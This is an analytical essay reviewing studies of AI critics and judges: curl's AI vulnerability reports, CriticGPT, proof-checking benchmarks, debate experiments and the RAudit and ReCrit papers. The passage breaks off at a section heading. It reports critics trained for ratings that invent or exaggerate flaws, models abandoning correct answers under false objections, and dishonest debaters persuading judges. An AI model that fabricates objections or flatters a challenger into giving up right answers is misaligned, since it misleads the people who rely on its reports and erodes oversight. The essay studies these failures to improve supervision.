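The OSS Scanner's precision was 11% counting only vulnerabilities and 91% counting all bugs. Most of its errors were exaggerations of real faults, but one finding had the problem backwards, and the change it recommended would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The 11% might have been higher before the team recently became stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

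Nobody could have collected a bounty from curl for these findings, so a bounty can't explain the exaggeration. But AI companies gain publicity when their models find vulnerabilities, and Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing".

However, in September Luna Tong of Anthropic had already used the OSS Scanner to find one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. A team that had stopped reading AI-assisted reports because of the slop in 2025 would have missed the vulnerability.

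### Too many true reports

Suppose a project received 100 reports in 2025, of which five described vulnerabilities. If it received 200 in 2026 and 15.5% were confirmed, about 31 would describe vulnerabilities. Stenberg says roughly another 43% of this year's reports concerned ordinary bugs, which would add 86. The maintainers would still have 83 false alarms to reject, along with far more real faults to fix.

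After confirming that a report is true, the team also has to write a fix, work out which versions of the software have the bug and publish a description for users. In May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The team published 18 vulnerabilities with the June release, a record at the time according to Stenberg, and 22 with the October release.

When many people search the same code with similar tools, they find the same bugs. Tarreau said the Linux kernel list now receives duplicates every day, which almost never happened before. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that maintainers were wasting their time on duplicates. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost unmanageable*, the project's rules now treat bugs found with AI as public knowledge, and reporters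 have to verify a demonstration of the bug and include it.

The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July to rest and catch up on other work. Stenberg said this was possibly their best decision in a long while, but he did not yet know whether attackers had taken advantage of the pause. Since 26 October, the team has asked people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public, where outsiders can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. Attackers can read the public reports too, so they have longer to exploit a vulnerability before users receive the fix.

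Ignoring minor vulnerabilities would save more time, but Stenberg says the curl team can't do this. Vulnerabilities receive public identification numbers, and if the team refuses to issue one for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue it. The team can only be stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid curl's rewards for years, has stopped accepting new submissions. Until then, 80% of its payments had gone to finding flaws and 20% to fixing them. HackerOne said AI had changed the balance between discoveries and the capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. More money for fixes would pay for the work that is now scarce. The OSS Scanner, an AI tool, proposed patches for several of the bugs it found in curl, and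 a few were almost exactly right, but most of the fixes took human effort. When Stenberg described the results in November, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

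## How often do AI critics invent flaws?

As the scans of curl showed, an AI critic can raise false alarms even when nobody offers a bounty. How often it does depends on how developers trained it, what the user asked for, and how much of the work it reviewed was sound. Studies differ on all three, so a rate of 20% in one may mean something different from 20% in another.

### Where the pressure to invent comes from

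Developers often reward a critic for writing critiques that people rate highly, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT, its critic of computer code. This creates some of the pressure to invent flaws. McAleese and colleagues, who built CriticGPT, warned that raters may struggle to check obscure claims. Suppose one critique of a program describes a real bug, and another describes the same bug and adds three obscure complaints about a software library. A rater who has never used the library can't easily check the complaints, so she may rate the longer critique higher because it looks more thorough.

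The training set can also favour objections. Suppose 80 of every 100 proofs contain an error, and the model earns a point for each correct verdict. A model that can't tell good proofs from bad ones earns 80 points per 100 proofs by rejecting everything and 20 by accepting everything. Training then rewards objections, though the developers never intended it to. If the model later checks proofs of which 80% are sound and still rejects everything, it will be wrong 80% of the time.

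A prompt such as "list the bugs in this program" implies that the program has bugs. If it has none and the model can't say so, the model has to invent a flaw or exaggerate a trivial one.

### Critiques of summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early OpenAI critic, a language model trained to criticise summaries of stories and articles. It learned by imitating critiques that people had written, without reinforcement learning. The model had to produce a critique even if the summary was perfect, so the researchers also trained it to estimate whether a summary had any flaw and whether a given critique was valid and helpful. A user could then ask for critiques only of summaries that seemed flawed, and ignore critiques with a low score.

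In the main experiment, people listed as many flaws as they could find in a summary, and some of them also saw up to eight critiques from the model. Those who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws. For summaries written by the model, critiques raised the share in which people found any flaw from 54% to 78%. This increase could mean that the model pointed out real flaws or that people accepted false ones.

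To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers used summaries with a deliberate flaw and asked each summary's writer to judge the critiques of it. People found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the critiques made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it.

Precision hardly changed, but the number of invalid critiques rose because people wrote more critiques. The figures work out to about 0.4 invalid critiques per summary with the model's help and 0.2 without it. The model's own precision may have been lower than 71%, since people could ignore any suggestion they didn't believe. The test also didn't include any sound summaries, for which every serious objection would have been false.

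### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues added reinforcement learning and moved from summaries to code. Contractors inserted bugs for CriticGPT's training and could consult a critic as they worked. The researchers asked them to check that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

Most of the training data came from code with inserted bugs. If a rater knows that line 12 contains a bug, she can easily tell whether a critique found it. Raters agreed less often about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse. But a critic that sees mostly broken code gets little practice at recognising correct code.

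Raters recorded separately on the form whether a critique contained at least one "nitpick" and at least one "fake problem". The results therefore count critiques, not individual claims. If a critique makes four claims and each independently has a 10% chance of being invented, the critique has a 34% chance of containing at least one invented claim.

CriticGPT's critiques contained far more nitpicks and invented problems than those of human reviewers, and ChatGPT's contained the most. Raters still preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, and more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

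Training a critic with rewards doesn't always make it invent more flaws. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same model, but CriticGPT's raters were told to favour accuracy and often knew where the bug was. Even so, McAleese and colleagues described its rate of nitpicks and invented bugs as "still quite high".

CriticGPT reviewed a program that was supposed to open files only from a particular folder. It correctly pointed out that the program would also accept some folders with similar names. It then claimed that opening files only for reading could create "unintended vulnerabilities", although the task had not mentioned writing to files.

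#### Trading bugs caught against bugs invented

The researchers also developed a search method that can make critiques longer or shorter without retraining the critic:

1. The critic has to quote a passage of the code and comment on it. It does this four times.
2. The model that predicts human ratings scores the four attempts, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The critic extends each of these with another quotation and comment, again in four versions. Three rounds of this bring the total to 28 critiques.
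4. The search picks the critique with the highest score after adding a bonus for each quotation.

For example, suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. Critiques chosen with a larger bonus catch more bugs but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would best help people rate other models' output, because testing each setting would have required a separate, expensive round of training.

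#### People working with the critic

In another test, contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than critiques people wrote alone.

Raters preferred these joint critiques to purely human ones 60% of the time, no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to human ones. Removing some of the invented flaws evidently did little to improve the overall rating, and CriticGPT was trained to score well on that kind of rating.

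#### What happened on work that was mostly sound

All of these results come from code with a known bug. McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers, mostly not code, from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

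CriticGPT therefore seems to have found many errors that people had missed. But in the other 76% of cases its objection was false, too minor to matter much, or real but unconvincing to the reviewer. The reviewer may also have believed some false objections among the 24%.

An earlier version of the critic did not significantly help people with difficult programming problems. They had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. They saw a critique of each but could not run the code. The researchers suspect that the critic couldn't find the bugs in the failed solutions. If a critic objects to both solutions but misses the real bug, people have little basis for choosing between them.

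### Why the share of sound work matters

Suppose a developer tests a critic on 100 programs, 90 of which have a bug. The critic finds the bug in 72 of those 90, and reports a nonexistent bug in 5 of the 10 programs without one. Of its 77 reports, 72 are real, a precision of 94%.

A company then uses the critic on 100 programs, only ten of which have a bug. At the same rates, it finds eight real bugs and invents 45. Precision falls to 15%, although the critic hasn't changed. The developer could have predicted this from the 50% rate on sound programs, but ten programs are too few to measure that rate well. If the test had included only programs with bugs, the developer would have had no estimate of the rate at all.

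### Tests with sound and flawed solutions

Some newer tests include enough correct work to measure false alarms. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions to hard questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. Experts identified which solutions were correct and what was wrong with the others. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 then judged the solutions and described any errors they found, with no reward for objecting.

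This test's main score, F1, doesn't show how often a model raised a false alarm. Half of the 382 science solutions were correct, and the best model scored 0.799. It could have received that score by wrongly rejecting 64 of the 191 correct solutions and accepting no flawed ones, or by rejecting no correct solutions and accepting 96 flawed ones.

False alarm rates can vary greatly between subjects. OpenAI's o3-mini rejected none of 62 correct medical answers, about 23% of 95 correct mathematics solutions and about 45% of 191 correct science solutions.

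Recchia and colleagues also found that noticing a solution is wrong is a different skill from explaining why. On the flawed science solutions, the best model named the same first error as the experts 69% of the time, according to an AI grader. The remaining cases include errors the model missed as well as errors it described wrongly, so the other 31% isn't a rate of invented flaws either.

Criticism with the right verdict but the wrong reason was particularly hard to assess. For example, a critic might correctly say that a program is broken but blame the wrong part of it. The best model correctly explained what was wrong with such criticism 40% of the time, while human programmers did so 26% of the time.

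Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, tested eleven models on 888 proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level mathematics, all written by AI. A proof counted as valid only if experts found no errors in it, not even minor ones. The published error counts suggest that roughly half were valid. Five of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Valid proofs it rejected | Invalid proofs it rejected |
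|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% |

Models that caught more bad proofs generally rejected more good ones too, although GPT-5.2 caught fewer bad proofs than GPT-5.5 and rejected more good ones. All the models probably rejected good proofs more often than they would in ordinary use, because Kong and colleagues had selected proofs that an AI checker found hard to judge.

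GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of them to excessive strictness. For example, a model might reject a proof for using a standard approximation without repeating its routine derivation. The omission is real, so such a rejection is closer to exaggerating a trivial fault than to inventing one. The instructions may have contributed, since the models were instructed to "judge conservatively" when a step was plausible but not fully justified. The classification had no separate category for made-up errors, so it can't show how many of the 95 rejections contained one.

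A model can also invent an error in a proof that really is invalid. Another AI model graded the models' reasons by comparing them with the experts' notes. A correct rejection earned full credit if it identified every relevant error and made no important false claims. It earned three quarters if it found the main error but missed lesser ones or added a few minor false claims, and half if it missed the main error.

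GPT-5.5's score on invalid proofs fell from 73.3 to 55.1 under this system, so its correct rejections earned about three quarters of the credit on average. That would happen if it always found the main error but never gave a complete account, or if half of its explanations were perfect and the other half missed the main error. The score shows that many explanations were faulty, but it doesn't measure how many errors the models invented.

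### AI checks of published papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas or tables that contradict the text. One copy of GPT-5 listed possible mistakes and another tried to remove the false alarms, at a cost of less than $0.50 per paper. Experts then checked each reported error separately, which gives a more direct measure of precision.

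Researchers examined 316 mistakes that an AI checker reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. The other 53 were false alarms, almost one per paper. Some came from errors in converting the papers to text. In one case, the software lost a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as a mistake. In another, the checker objected to a paper's use of the letter Z for a set of probabilities, although the paper had defined it. These look like honest mistakes that the checker would have made whatever its incentives.

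However, Bianchi and colleagues chose the 60 papers at random from those in which the checker had already reported at least one potentially serious mistake. Only 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where they were published, met that condition. Precision may be lower in the rest, where real mistakes could be rarer. The people who judged the reports had also built the checker, and whether an explanation is imprecise enough to count as a mistake is partly a matter of opinion.

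The checker reported at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 papers, or 99.2%. Some papers presumably contain no mistakes, but nobody knows which, so the study can't measure how often the checker reports mistakes in a paper that has none. If its precision were 83.2% across all the papers, about 2,000 of its roughly 11,650 reports would be false.

The checker didn't consistently exaggerate how serious mistakes were. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, it rated 76 as potentially serious, and the researchers agreed on 62 of those. They also considered 24 mistakes serious that the checker had rated as minor.

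To measure recall, the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five papers they had helped write. The checker found 60% of the mistakes. Inserting errors is a good way to measure misses because the researchers know what the checker should find. It doesn't measure false alarms unless someone also examines everything else the checker reports.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of the errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The study did not measure false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence in a paper might also score well. Combining the systems caught more errors here, but it could also combine their false alarms.

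### Critics that were only asked for an opinion

Bianchi, Recchia, Litvak and their colleagues used existing models and did not reward them for objecting, and neither did Kong and colleagues when they compared the eleven models. A low rate of false alarms in such a test doesn't show that incentives are harmless, because the models had no chance to learn what earns a reward. The untrained critics in Elasky and colleagues' study did not fabricate objections to correct answers, but Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to nitpick when it was rewarded for winning votes.

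CriticGPT was trained with rewards, but its raters were told to mark down invented problems, and nearly all the code it reviewed in training had a bug. Its results therefore don't show what would happen if raters couldn't recognise invented problems, or if most of the code were sound.

Kong and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they measured false alarms before and after training their own proof checker. They rewarded it for agreeing with experts, not for objecting. However, they had asked the experts to label proofs that were difficult to judge, and many of these turned out to be flawed. Objecting was therefore often the right answer in training, as in the example with 80 flawed proofs out of 100. They tested each version on 94 proofs that they had kept out of the training set:

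| Version of the checker | Valid proofs it rejected | Invalid proofs it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.9% | 51.6% |
| Rewarded for the right verdict | 34.5% | 67.3% |
| Rewarded for the right verdict and reasons | 33.9% | 72.1% |
| Same reward, with more expert-labelled proofs | 43.2% | 79.8% |
| Same reward, with about 1,200 sound proofs added | 18.6% | 77.0% |

Rewarding the checker for good reasons as well as correct verdicts helped it catch more bad proofs, but hardly reduced its false alarms. Adding more expert-labelled proofs made false alarms more common, because most of the new proofs were again flawed.

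The researchers then used the experts' corrections to repair flawed proofs and added the repaired versions to the training set. The checker's false alarm rate fell by more than half, and it still caught almost as many bad proofs. The test had only 94 proofs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a change that large is unlikely to be chance. A developer can therefore make a critic much less prone to false alarms by training it on more examples of correct work, without changing what it is rewarded for.

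## Are human and AI judges persuaded by false objections?

The harm an invented flaw does depends on f, the chance that the judge accepts a false report. The examples so far assumed a value for f, but experimenters can measure something close to it by showing people or AI models an objection to a correct answer and counting how often they abandon the answer. The results depend heavily on how the objection reaches the judge and on whether anyone defends the answer.

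### Do harsh critics seem more intelligent?

For "Brilliant but Cruel" (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile altered *New York Times* book reviews to make them positive or negative, then asked people to rate the reviewers' intelligence and competence. People considered the negative reviewers smarter, according to the blog post *The cruelty incentive* (2023). The post also describes an earlier article that found people became more critical when they thought their audience had a higher status than they did. Critics may therefore exaggerate faults to impress someone, even if nobody pays them.

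Amabile measured what people thought of the reviewer, not whether they believed the criticism. Someone can find a hostile reviewer clever without being persuaded by the review. But a judge who can't check a complaint may rely on how competent the critic seems, which could be a poor guide. In *A Festschrift for Teresa Amabile*, Justin Berg offers initial evidence that optimistic and benevolent people may evaluate creative ideas more accurately than critical people do.

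### People facing an AI adviser

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether difficult factual claims about COVID-19 were true. Half the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. Each participant gave a verdict, discussed the claim with the AI model GPT-4o for three rounds, and then gave a final verdict. In some sessions a single AI adviser argued for a randomly assigned side, and in others two advisers argued for opposite sides.

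The lone adviser disagreed with the participant's first verdict in 223 sessions. In 83 of these the participant was wrong, and the adviser's true objection changed the verdict 75% of the time. In the other 140 the participant was right, and a false objection still changed the verdict 51% of the time. In the earlier formula, s was therefore 0.75 and f was 0.51. About 133 verdicts changed to match the adviser's, about 71 of them from right to wrong, so the precision of the accepted objections was only 47%.

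Participants were much less likely to abandon a correct verdict when a second adviser defended it. Among those with mainstream views who began with the right verdict, 60% switched when a lone adviser argued against it, compared with about 13% when another adviser also argued for it.

Across all the debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, so the dishonest side still won about three in ten. With a lone adviser, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Many of the participants' first verdicts were probably guesses, since they were right only a little more often than chance, and people give up a guess more easily than a considered view. On the other hand, nobody had trained these advisers to win, and a model trained to persuade people might do better with a false objection.

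Carro and colleagues also found that debates made human judges more accurate, but not every experiment has found this. Elasky and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that debate has helped when the debaters can quote from a text the judge can't read, and that the benefit shrinks when the judge can read it too. They cite two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues in which debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

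### AI judges and critics that may agree

Elasky and colleagues replaced the human judge with an AI model. Their debates worked as follows:

1. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem.
2. Another copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees that the solution is correct.
3. The proposer and critic each make two speeches.
4. A weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is correct.

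For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions after hearing only the proposer defend them. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 80%, but its macro-F1 is 0.44, the average of 0.89 for the correct solutions and zero for the incorrect ones.

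| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic (points) | Correct solutions the critic rejected | How often the judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 2.8% | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 1.3% | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 4.7% | 99%, 98% |
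| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 4.4% | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 16.4% | 67%, 53% |

The last two changes in score are too small to distinguish from zero. The figures for checking come from another AI model that rated a sample of correct verdicts, and no human has confirmed its ratings.

The paper's main text describes critics that helped without fabricating objections to correct answers. That is nearly true of the logic puzzles, where an appendix reports false objections in 0.8% to 1.7% of debates, but the range for code is 3.0% to 10.7%. These are shares of all debates, including those about incorrect solutions, where an objection can't be a false alarm. The rates in the table are higher because they cover only debates about correct solutions. The paper calls all these objections fabricated, but some may be honest mistakes.

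In one logic puzzle, the critic worked out the right answer, then misread the proposer's grid and claimed it had a 7 where it had a 6. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated its claim. In a programming task, the critic traced a correct program step by step but left out a line that reduced a counter. It concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3, and repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out. Elasky and colleagues think false objections were more common for code because a false trace looks plausible to a judge that doesn't run the program. A false rule for a logic puzzle has to fit several worked examples.

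The paper doesn't report how often judges accepted a particular false objection. However, judges in all five pairings rejected correct solutions no more often with a critic than after hearing the proposer alone. In the weakest pairing, the critic wrongly objected in 10.7% of debates, but the judge wrongly rejected the solution in 7.5%, compared with 10.3% without a critic.

In that pairing, the proposer's chance to reply seems to have mattered. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, it wrongly rejected 11.4% of solutions. The later speeches reduced this to 7.5%, but they also raised the share the judge wrongly accepted from 11.1% to 14.9%. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the later speeches hardly changed the verdicts.

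### Checking an objection or treating it as testimony

A judge can check an objection or treat it as testimony, weighing it by who made it and how convincing it sounds. Elasky and colleagues illustrate checking with a programming task about trees, which are networks that branch out from a single root. A node's subtree is that node and everything below it. Given a number of nodes, n, and a target, s, the program must build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists.

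The smallest possible total comes from a star, in which every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree has n nodes and the other n − 1 subtrees have one each, so the total is:

n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

With three nodes, the total can't be less than 5. The proposer's program rejected only targets below n, so it would try to build a three-node tree with a total of 3.

Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, found that they worked, and accepted the program. In the debate, it derived the minimum and tried n = 3 and s = 3. It could do the addition itself, so it correctly rejected the program without having to trust anyone.

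The example is better evidence of how checking works than of what prompted the check. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, say that the critic pointed out the minimum. But in the transcript, the critic reported no bugs in its opening statement and defended the program in its first speech. It gave the correct minimum in its reasoning before that speech, where it also decided to keep defending the program.

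A judge that relies on testimony can dismiss true objections as well as accept false ones. In another task, the proposer's program printed 4 when n was 0, although the correct answer was 1. The critic pointed to this case but said that the program would print 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote in a table that the program handled n = 0 separately and printed 1, but the program contained no such step. The judge dismissed the objection and reported 99% confidence in its verdict.

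Telling a judge to be sceptical doesn't reliably solve the problem. The original instructions told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and verify the solution themselves. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it, wrongly claiming that it corrupted a list. The line just above the supposed bug prevented that corruption.

When the researchers removed the sceptical instructions, Qwen3.5-35B became much better at judging solutions without a critic, and the benefit of adding a critic fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. gpt-oss-20B judged worse with the simpler instructions, partly because it more often gave verdicts in the wrong format. The gain from a critic therefore depends a good deal on the judge's instructions. It also depends on the judge's ability, since the gain was only 3.3 points when the stronger Qwen3.5-122B judged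 with the original instructions.

These untrained critics had no reason to object to everything, because their instructions said they would lose if they disagreed with a solution that the judge accepted as correct. In the three pairings where debate helped, between 85% and 97% of the critic's objections concerned solutions that were wrong. The judges' scores were within three points of the critic's own, so a judge that simply followed the critic would have scored about as well. If training made the critic object to every solution, as Kenton and colleagues' critic nearly did, a judge that followed it would reject every correct solution. The high rates of checking suggest that the better judges would resist, but the experiment didn't test this.

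### Giving up a right answer

An AI model also acts as a judge when someone objects to its answer. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions about subjects such as medicine, logic and common sense. They selected questions on which two models disagreed and used one model's answer as an objection to the other's. The objection was false in roughly half of the cases, where the challenged model was right, and true in the rest.

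The researchers presented the same disagreement in several ways. The model sometimes saw both answers side by side and had to choose between them. In other versions, the objection came as the user's next message in the conversation. Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

| How the objection reached the model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side, with full reasoning | 31.1% | 55.7% |
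| Follow-up message with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Follow-up message with half the reasoning cut out | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Follow-up message with only the answer, for the model to assess | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

A false objection was more persuasive with detailed reasoning than without it, but only if the message asked the model to assess the objection. The content of the reasoning also mattered. In a sample of 319 disagreements, another AI model rated the objection's reasoning slightly better than the original reasoning when the objection succeeded, and clearly worse when it failed.

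But the most persuasive message, "The answer should be C", contained no reasoning. It included no request to assess anything, so some models may have treated it as an instruction. It also led models to correct the most wrong answers, so someone who counted only corrections could mistake it for good criticism. If half of the objections are true, an objection that the model accepts in this form has only a 55% chance of being right. The chance is 64% when the model compares the answers side by side.

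Seven of the eight models were more likely to abandon a right answer when the objection came as a follow-up than when they saw the answers side by side. The rates were 23.5% and 13.4% for GPT-4.1, and 80.3% and 43.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o mini did the opposite. These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions, since models tend to disagree about questions that are hard or ambiguous. Kim and Khashabi recommend that people who want to correct a model start a new session and ask it to compare the two answers.

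#### Critiques from an auditor that doesn't know the answer

In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) studied what happens when the critic examines a model's reasoning instead of proposing another answer. Their critic was an AI model that didn't know the correct answer and checked only whether the reasoning supported the conclusion. It criticised five models' answers to 1,000 problems about cause and effect. Each problem contained a trap, such as two things that rise together because of a third.

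The models abandoned between 21% and 32% of their right answers after the critique. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still corrected enough wrong answers to raise their overall accuracy, by 9.7 and 8.0 percentage points respectively. The changes in accuracy for the other three models were too small to distinguish from zero. About half of the errors the auditor detected remained uncorrected.

Models switched from right to wrong answers about 2% of the time in mathematics, compared with 30% on the causal problems. A model can redo a sum, but it is harder to be sure that a causal argument has no gap. Judges may therefore be most vulnerable to false objections on subjects where answers are hard to check, which are also where people most need critics.

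False objections could still succeed in mathematics, though. In one problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that the fees on a house sale exceeded the budget by $9,500. A user had suggested a wrong answer, $11,403, and the auditor politely asked whether this meant the calculation had missed a setup fee. The problem mentioned no such fee, but the model agreed that there must be one and changed its answer to $11,403.

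A firmer tone had mixed effects. In mathematics, where a user had given the model a wrong hint, an authoritative auditor restored more right answers than a polite one. On the causal problems, the authoritative tone made GPT-3.5 abandon right answers more often, by 14.8 percentage points, and didn't help it fix more wrong ones. Tone had little effect on GPT-4o.

These rates are uncertain because they depend on which AI model graded the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to abandon 17.1% of its right answers when GPT-4o was the grader, but 33.3% when GPT-5.2 graded the same responses. Most of the models tested are also old by now. The auditor had no incentive to object, so a critic rewarded for persuading the models might have led them to abandon more right answers.

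### Training a model to keep right answers

A developer could reward a model for having the right answer after a critique, but this treats an answer that was right all along the same as one that the model corrected. It also treats a model that abandoned a right answer the same as one that never knew it. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, rewarded the change instead:

| Before the critique | After the critique | Reward |
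|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model is 45% sure of the one it gave. If it keeps that answer, its average reward is 0.45 × 0.6 − 0.55 × 0.1, or about 0.22. If it switches, its average reward is 0.55 × 1.0 − 0.45 × 1.0, or 0.10. The model does better by keeping an answer that is probably wrong. Switching gives a higher average reward only if the model is less than about 41% sure of its first answer. These rewards make it harder for a false objection to succeed, but some true objections will also fail.

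Xu and colleagues trained two small models on science questions with this reward. During training, the feedback randomly challenged the model's answer, supported it, or neutrally asked the model to check it, so the model could not tell from the tone alone whether to switch. Average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for the smaller model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for the larger one. A reward that depended only on the final answer brought little improvement.

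Part of the gain came from a separate model that cleaned up the final answers before scoring. The feedback also pressured the model without arguing for any particular flaw, so a model that has learned not to give in to "are you sure?" might still believe a detailed account of a bug that doesn't exist.

Larger models can have the same weakness without this training. After criticism, Qwen3-max changed a right answer to a wrong one on about 7% of biology questions, which was about one in seven of the questions it had originally answered correctly. It corrected fewer wrong answers than that, so its accuracy fell from 51.2% to 48.8%.

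### When a few fact-checks make the judge worse

The judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment could see the whole solution, but in practice a judge may be able to check only a few claims. A 2026 experiment tested that situation with debates about fictional worlds, which the judge couldn't have learned about in training. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote descriptions of three imaginary continents and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B had access to the descriptions and argued for opposite answers.

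The judge saw only the debate. In some versions it could also ask a fact-checker, another copy of Llama 3.3 70B, whether the description supported a particular statement. The fact-checker could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". Each figure below comes from 318 debates:

| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest side's wins, larger judge (70B) | Dishonest side's wins, smaller judge (8B) |
|---|---|---|
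| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

The larger judge did almost perfectly when it couldn't check anything. With two questions, it chose the dishonest side five times as often.

For this judge, about 60% of the new mistakes happened because the fact-checker wrongly rejected something the honest debater had said. In one debate, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty of iron "without dispute". The description said the government had paid, but didn't mention whether anyone disputed it. The fact-checker should have replied "not addressed", but it replied "no", which gave the judge an apparently official reason to distrust the honest debater.

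About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes had another cause. The judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and concluded that the debater's whole argument was better. A critic can exploit this kind of mistake without saying anything false. For example, one question asked whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economic position. The judge might confirm that the country lost its supply of tin, which sounds like a serious objection to the view that the blockade helped. But the country also built an iron industry that produced more than its old bronze industry had.

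Better fact-checking might prevent many of the larger judge's mistakes, since many of them began with a wrong reply. The smaller judge would also have to learn which facts matter. When the larger judge could ask up to 20 questions, the dishonest side won none of the debates, though there were only 39.

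## Can a dishonest debater win by objecting to a sound argument?

Dishonest debaters won some debates in these experiments, but under the rules judges could handle objections as they liked. Theorists have asked whether stricter rules could stop false objections from succeeding. Irving and colleagues hoped that lies are easier to refute than to tell. If they are, debate should protect sound arguments as well as expose bad ones, because a false objection is also a lie.

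*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review. A reviewer claims a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the function and defends its result. The reviewer replies that one step calls a library function that doesn't work as the programmer thinks. The programmer cites the documentation, and the reviewer says the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can now look up the version without understanding the rest of the code, and the reviewer loses if he invented the problem.

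Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that under the original proposal, judges vote against any debater caught in a lie. If a debater fails to refute an argument, the judge can also take that as proof that the argument is right. Irving and his co-authors proved that with perfect play, a judge with limited time can settle questions that would take far too long to work out directly, but their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

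### When the objector has to name a step

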